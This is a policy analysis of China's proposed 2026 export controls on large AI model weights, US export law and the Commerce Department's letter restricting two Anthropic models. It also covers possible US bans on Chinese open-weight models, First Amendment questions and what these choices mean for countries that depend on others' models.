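EU and state laws let developers publish a model's weights without prior approval. In October 2026, China proposed requiring developers of its largest and strongest models to get an export licence before publishing, though it promised to grant the licences almost automatically. Meanwhile, American officials were considering how to keep Chinese models out. Trivium China's *Kimi K3 Was So Good It Freaked Out Two Governments* had already described both governments as putting pressure on the same models from opposite sides.

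### China's draft export catalogue

China's commerce and science ministries issued Announcement No. 48 on 16 October 2026. The announcement proposes adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to a catalogue of technologies that companies may export only with a licence or not at all. The public had until 15 November to comment.

A second measure took effect immediately and applies until the revised catalogue is in force: anyone who wants to export a listed technology must first register the export with the commerce ministry. The Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026) explains in *技术出口目录修订* ("Revising the technology export catalogue") that registering is not the same as getting a licence, and that the licence requirements are still only a proposal.

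The most important item for very large models covers their "core technology". This means the weights, key checkpoints (versions saved during training), source code, architecture, and methods for speeding up training and inference. The item has three thresholds:

- training compute of at least 10^26 FLOP
- at least 2 trillion parameters
- a place in the world's top ten

Press summaries such as Shivam's *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (2026) list the thresholds without making clear whether a model must meet all of them. Meeting one is enough, according to Jincheng Tongda & Neal, Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) and ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). ChinaTalk reports that no Chinese model released by 20 October had reached the threshold of 10^26 FLOP in estimated training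 compute, and that the largest were at roughly a fifth of that. A rule that required all three thresholds would therefore have covered none of these models.

Kimi K3's parameter count alone qualifies it under the draft, but the draft exempts technology that is already public, and Moonshot published K3's weights in July. The table applies the draft, as the commerce ministry explained it to reporters, to K3 and to a hypothetical successor that also has more than 2 trillion parameters.

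| What Moonshot does | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Leaves K3's published weights on the Hub | Outside the controls |
| Sells K3's unpublished training code to a foreign company | Needs a licence |
| Publishes the successor's weights | Automatic licence |
| Gives the successor's weights to a foreign cloud company before publishing them | Needs a licence, probably an ordinary one |
| Runs the successor on its own cloud servers abroad | Automatic licence possible |
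| Sells access to the successor through an API or app | Outside the controls |

The fourth case could affect how well a release goes. Several providers offered K3 on the day its weights came out, and the vLLM and SGLang teams had prepared their software in advance. If partners abroad need unpublished weights or design details for such preparations, Moonshot would have to apply for a licence well before the release. Shivam cites Alex Colville of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, who thinks the new requirements could delay or prevent partnerships with global cloud companies.

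### The parameter and top-ten thresholds

The EU and the three American states use training compute as their main threshold, so China's use of parameters is unusual. ChinaTalk thinks a parameter threshold fits Chinese developers better, because they have fewer chips and tend to build mixture-of-experts models, which have many parameters but need relatively little compute. By Epoch AI's count, only four Chinese models released since mid-2024 have at least 2 trillion parameters: Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen 3.8.

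A developer can easily stay below the limit by building a model with 1.9 trillion parameters. The limit may soon be outdated, since Moonshot's models grew from one trillion to 2.8 trillion parameters in a year. The ministry says it will remove technologies from the catalogue once they are no longer advanced.

The top-ten threshold is much vaguer. A model can qualify through its overall performance, a specialised ability, safety, training efficiency, the number of requests it handles worldwide, or other measures. The draft refers to mainstream testing organisations and large industrial platforms but doesn't specify which rankings count. ChinaTalk points out that rankings often disagree, and that counting requests could include weaker models that are popular.

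DeepSeek V4 Flash, for example, has nearly 300 billion parameters, far below the limit, but it processed more tokens on OpenRouter than any other model in June 2026. If OpenRouter counts as a large industrial platform, a similarly popular successor would need a licence. A free trial could then affect whether a model needs a licence, because it can increase usage. Xiaomi's free offer helped MiMo-V2-Flash gain more than a quarter of OpenRouter's open-model tokens.

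Other items in the draft could cover an open-weight model. A developer would need a licence to export a model trained on "important data", a category in Chinese data law, and could not export one trained on the more sensitive "core data". An exception applies if important data make up no more than 0.1 percent of the training data and the developer meets several other conditions. Another item would ban the export of AI technology that can write and disguise malicious code and attack critical systems, if it meets certain thresholds. Automatic licences are available only for technologies on the licensed list, so a new model that fell under this ban could not use one.

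### What has happened since October

Chinese developers have continued to publish weights. On 22 October an account run by the state broadcaster said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open releases and overseas licensing, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用* ("DeepSeek and MiniMax have registered and completed open-sourcing and overseas licensing"). The account did not say which models were involved, and state media have an interest in showing that the system works smoothly. Neither company appears on Epoch's list of developers with models above 2 trillion parameters. They may have registered because of the top-ten threshold or another item, or as a precaution.

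By mid-November some companies were withholding more of their models' capabilities or weights. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent reduced the hacking abilities of its Hy4 model before release and that Moonshot did something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba presented its newest flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights.

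The draft gives companies a reason to do this, but probably not the only one. CrowdStrike, an American security company, had reported in October that hackers used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries. Tencent's chief AI scientist said publicly that models would soon be able to do real harm. Alibaba had kept earlier flagship models closed, including Qwen3-Max in 2025, so its decision is weak evidence that government policy has changed.

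The rules were still unsettled in late November. Akin wrote on 20 November that the list of controlled technologies and the range of activities that companies must register could change. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), posted on 3 December, still described the catalogue changes as a proposal.

### Whether Beijing is closing its models off

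Thorbecke, in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, argues that Beijing is making clear that it can stop the flow of open models, but is not doing so. The draft mostly supports this. The ministry said that open-source releases would get automatic licences, with exports going ahead more or less as soon as the company files. Officials could instead have put new open releases under ordinary licensing, or left them out of their explanation and let companies guess. *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, in the state newspaper Global Times, repeated the ministry's message for foreign readers.

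The drafting history supports the same conclusion. etnet's *【ＡＩ】玉淵譚天：DeepSeek及MiniMax已完成開源和海外授權使用* (2026) ("Yuyuan Tantian: DeepSeek and MiniMax have completed open-sourcing and overseas licensing") reports that work on the revision began in the first half of 2026. It cites two Chinese lawyers who say officials changed the AI items in response to companies' concerns. Those companies want foreign users and presumably asked to keep open releases possible.

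However, even automatic licensing of restricted technology would give officials a chance to delay a release or ask for changes, perhaps without any public decision. China already issues automatic licences for some ordinary goods, mainly to monitor trade. Colville says it is unclear what immediate clearance would mean in practice.

In August, Webster (2026) wrote in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the Chinese government could already stop a Chinese company from releasing weights, by legal or other means. He concluded that it had not found the risks of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 unacceptable. The draft catalogue would turn this informal power into a routine procedure. It would also give officials better information about what companies export, an effect ChinaTalk suggests for the interim registration.

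Webster thinks Chinese officials are confident that they can control dissidents at home, with or without open models, but that cyberattacks on Chinese interests could change Beijing's mind. The proposed ban on malicious-code technology fits this view. The evidence so far favours the reading that Beijing is keeping its options open. A final catalogue without automatic licences for open releases, or a known case of officials blocking such a release, would be strong evidence against this reading.

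Companies may also struggle to escape the rules by moving abroad. Exporters must register a change that puts Chinese technology under foreign ownership or control. ChinaTalk connects this requirement with Manus, a start-up that had moved from China to Singapore before Meta agreed to buy it in December 2025. Chinese authorities reviewed the deal and had it reversed.

### Published technology in US export law

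The US Export Administration Regulations cover technology and software with both civilian and military uses, but generally not once they are "published". Technology counts as published when its owner makes it available to the public without restricting how people pass it on, for instance by posting it on an open website. Posting a model openly therefore generally takes it outside the US regulations, whereas the Chinese draft would require a developer to apply before posting a controlled model.

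Not every open-weight release clearly qualifies as published. *The open weight paradox*, an essay on LessWrong, says that every open-weight model qualifies automatically. That is probably true of a model under the MIT licence on an open page, but it is more doubtful for a gated repository whose owner approves users one by one and forbids them to share the files. K3's licence restricts some commercial uses but allows redistribution, so there is a strong case that its weights are published.

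The Biden administration kept this exemption when it wrote the first export controls on model weights. Its AI diffusion rule of January 2025 mainly covered advanced chips, but it also created a category, ECCN 4E091, for the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The category did not cover published weights. It also left out closed models less powerful than the best open ones, since controlling them would have achieved little.

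According to the essay, these exemptions made the controls on weights largely symbolic. But the rule was meant to keep the strongest closed models from reaching other countries, and officials had decided that the benefits of open models outweighed their risks for the time being. Even without the exemptions, the controls would have covered very little at first, because the threshold was about twice the training compute of the most advanced models of the time.

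In May 2025, two days before most of the diffusion rule's requirements were due to apply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it. ChinaTalk's October article describes the rule as rescinded. In ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*, the former White House official Chris McGuire says only that the administration is not enforcing the earlier controls. An exporter would notice little difference between a rescinded rule and an unenforced one, but an unenforced rule would be easier to revive. The exemption for published technology is much older and does not depend on the diffusion rule.

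### The letter to Anthropic

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a private letter about two of its closed models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The letter required a licence before any foreign person could use either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that a second letter on 26 June exempted certain trusted partners, and that Fable returned on 1 July with more safeguards while Mythos remained limited to approved American institutions. It also reports that the government never published the order in the Federal Register, where federal rules normally appear.

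Lawfare, a website on law and national security, notes that the US government had used such controls on chips but never on a model. That is true in practice, though the diffusion rule had formally covered some closed models. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 the next day and promoted it as a model that any company could download and run. Z.ai must have trained the model long before the letter, but the timing helped its sales pitch.

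The order worked because Anthropic ran the models on servers it controlled and could turn them off. Nobody could have shut down GLM-5.2 this way. The Commerce Department could probably use a similar letter to stop an American company from sending unpublished weights abroad. Whether the department could stop the company from publishing them is less clear, partly because of the First Amendment.

### Points of control that remain

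In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. The way people build and run very large models suggests several possible chokepoints.

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and ChinaTalk attributes the lower training compute of Chinese models to a shortage of computing power. The controls have slowed Chinese developers but have not stopped them from building strong models, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K3. Chip controls also affect who can run a model after its release. Someone in a restricted country can download K3 freely but may struggle to get the 16 or more GPUs needed to run it. They could rent GPUs in another country instead, so chip controls would have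 to cover rented computing too to prevent this.

Access to closed models is another possible chokepoint, because developers can train a new model on an older one's answers. According to the Manhattan Institute, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said that Moonshot had used Anthropic's Fable this way to build K3. The dates make it unlikely that Fable contributed much. It was available to the public for about three days in June and again from 1 July, and Moonshot put K3 on sale on 16 July. That left at most about 18 days to collect answers and train on them, which would be enough for some late fine-tuning but not for the main training of a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Moonshot could have used earlier Claude models for longer.

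Export controls can also apply to the information that users send to a model. An American engineer who pastes export-controlled drawings into Moonshot's online service may be sending them to China. If the engineer's company runs K3 on its own machines, the drawings stay there. A rule that pushed companies from downloaded weights towards Chinese online services would therefore increase the risk of sending controlled information to China.

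The last candidate is the company that hosts a model for others. Most people cannot run K3 themselves, so controlling American inference providers would affect more of its users than any order to Moonshot could. A ban would also have most of its effect through these providers.

### What a ban would require

*Where the Weight Lies* (Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers, 2026) examines what a ban on open-weight models would look like and whether anyone could implement it. The proposals under discussion in Washington are mostly narrower and aimed at China. According to Lawfare, the Trump administration was reportedly considering putting Moonshot on the Entity List, a list of foreign organisations that need special permission to receive American technology. It was also considering an executive order that would make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent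 said sanctions were "on the table".

Any ban on Chinese models would first have to define what counts as one. K3 is an easy case, but Qwen alone has more than 150,000 declared derivatives, many other models have no declared parent, and some American releases are modified Chinese models. DeepSeek's retrained version of Meta's Llama would be hard to classify. Anyone could avoid a ban that excluded derivatives by making a small change to a model, but a ban that included them would require American companies to investigate the history of every model they use.

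Next, the government would have to stop developers from publishing. It can give orders to American companies, but it has little direct power over a company in Beijing. Putting Moonshot on the Entity List would make it harder for the company to buy chips and software, but would not forbid Americans to download K3.

Restrictions would be easier to enforce against repositories. Hugging Face would have to obey a lawful order to remove K3, but copies would remain elsewhere, as copies of WizardLM-2 did after its removal, and Alibaba's ModelScope would still offer Chinese models.

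A ban would affect inference providers the most. If American providers had to drop K3, most of its American customers would lose their usual access within days. Some would switch to a provider abroad. Others would rent GPUs and run the model themselves, and the cloud company would normally not see which model they were running. To prevent people from running K3 on rented GPUs, the government would have to require cloud companies to inspect their customers' work, which would remove much of the privacy that attracts people to open weights.

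K3's licence requires large providers to have a separate agreement with Moonshot. Sanctions on Moonshot would normally forbid American companies to sign or carry out such an agreement, so large American providers would have to stop offering K3 or breach the licence. Small providers and companies that use K3 internally need no agreement, and could perhaps continue without dealing with Moonshot.

Finally, a ban on use would have to reach copies on private machines. The government could make compliance a condition of public contracts and check regulated businesses such as banks, but it would have little chance of finding a copy on a hobbyist's disk or a criminal's server. When the Commerce Department banned the Russian company Kaspersky's antivirus software in 2024, it stopped sales and updates but did not penalise people who kept using the product. A similar approach to open weights would be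 much more realistic than a ban on possession, but it would achieve less than it did with antivirus software because a downloaded model works without updates.

A ban would mostly change the behaviour of law-abiding companies that use providers. It makes sense if the main worry is hidden flaws in American business software, but much less sense as protection against criminals, who can get the weights elsewhere.

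### Whether weights are speech

*A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) says it is unclear whether weights are speech under the US Constitution, but recommends that any licensing system include First Amendment protections anyway. This is sensible because, without them, a court could strike down the whole system years after it began.

The closest precedents come from the 1990s, when the government required licences to export encryption software, even just by posting it online. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Another appeals court had reached a similar result in *Bernstein* but later withdrew its decision.

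The case for treating weights as speech is weaker than the case for source code. No person writes weights, and nobody can read 2.8 trillion numbers and learn what the developer wanted to say. But researchers study weights and publish them to share results, and a developer's choices affect what a model will output. A court could treat the files as partly expressive and partly functional, as an appeals court did in 2001 with a program for copying DVDs. The government can regulate what such a program does more easily than the ideas it expresses.

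The form of the restriction matters as much as the status of weights. A rule that requires permission before publication is a prior restraint, which American courts view with particular suspicion. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court ruled that film censors must decide quickly and justify any ban, and that a court must promptly review the decision. A licensing system for weights could include the same safeguards, along with published standards for refusing a licence. The private letter to Anthropic would be a poor model because outsiders could not see the reasons or the standard applied.

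A ban on Chinese models could raise First Amendment issues even though Moonshot itself probably has no First Amendment rights when it acts from Beijing. Americans have a right to receive foreign publications, and American developers may want to republish the model. In January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a law that would ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it, relying mainly on the risk that China could collect Americans' data. That reasoning would apply fairly well to Moonshot's online service but poorly to a local copy of K3, which does not need to send Moonshot anything.

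### The case for keeping models open

Lawfare reports that Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations have signed a letter warning the US government against broad restrictions on open models. Many of the signatories would benefit from the policy they recommend. Nvidia sells the chips used to run open models, and Microsoft rents out computers that run them. These interests help explain why competitors agree on the argument, though they don't make it wrong.

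The Cato Institute also opposes restrictions and says the greater danger now is to innovation and liberty. However, it accepts that people can reasonably discuss cybersecurity and the use of Chinese models in certain infrastructure. A rule that kept untested models out of power stations would therefore meet less resistance than a general ban. It would also be easier to enforce, because the government already knows who runs power stations.

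The Manhattan Institute wants the government to encourage more American open models, not just restrict Chinese ones. Its plan would give American AI companies the protection from antitrust law that they have already requested from Congress, in exchange for open releases on a set schedule.

The schedule addresses the irregular timing of American releases. A business that builds a product on an open model wants to know that a better version will follow. American releases also tend to have stricter licence terms than Chinese ones. According to the institute, 81 percent of Chinese releases above 20 billion parameters use the permissive Apache 2.0 or MIT licences, compared with 29 percent of American ones.

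The institute admits that its plan depends on a narrow range of models. These must be good enough to compete with Chinese models, safe enough to publish, and not so advanced that they reveal valuable secrets. The range will shrink if Chinese models keep improving, because a competitive American model would then be more dangerous too. A fixed schedule could also pressure testers to approve a model. The plan would work better if a failed test clearly postponed the release without removing the company's legal protection.

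An American alternative would probably reduce the use of Chinese models more than a ban on hosting them, at least outside the United States. But it does nothing about the risk of someone misusing an open model, and each new release could add to that risk. Supporters of the plan have to show that the independent tests would be good enough, including tests of what a model can do after hostile fine-tuning.

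### Countries that depend on others' models

Most countries have no developer that can match the leading American or Chinese companies, so decisions in Washington and Beijing can determine which models they get. After the letter to Anthropic, President Macron of France warned that it would damage both European economies and American AI companies if the United States could "turn off the switch" overnight. That same week, Rio de Janeiro's city government published its own open model, built on Alibaba's Qwen.

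*A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, from the Washington think tank CNAS, is about what policy researchers call "AI sovereignty", a country's ability to use AI on its own terms. If China's draft became law, Rio would keep its model, as would an Indian company that already runs DeepSeek on its own servers, because both have their own copies of the weights.

Such users could lose access to the next version. The loss would be small at first, but a model that isn't updated gradually falls behind. This matters most in cybersecurity, where attackers may have newer tools. Users could slow the decline by fine-tuning the old model, but they would need advanced chips, and the United States controls exports of many of these. A country that has the weights of a Chinese model can therefore still depend on American permission to get the hardware to run it.

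China could also use access to its models to win allies. Its commerce ministry promised extra help with technology exports for cooperation among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China has promoted. The ministry also said it supports AI development in poorer countries. Membership could become valuable if ordinary export licences became slow or hard to get.

Many companies do not need the strongest model available, and they have options outside the American and Chinese systems. South Korea's state-backed programme has produced the 688-billion-parameter A.X K2, and France's Mistral also publishes weights. National Law Review tells businesses that there is no third option, which may be right for those that do need the strongest model. A government worried about being cut off could support developers outside the United States and China, keep complete copies of several models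 from different countries, and secure the hardware to run at least one of them. Keeping copies is by far the cheapest of these measures, and it has to happen before a restriction takes effect.
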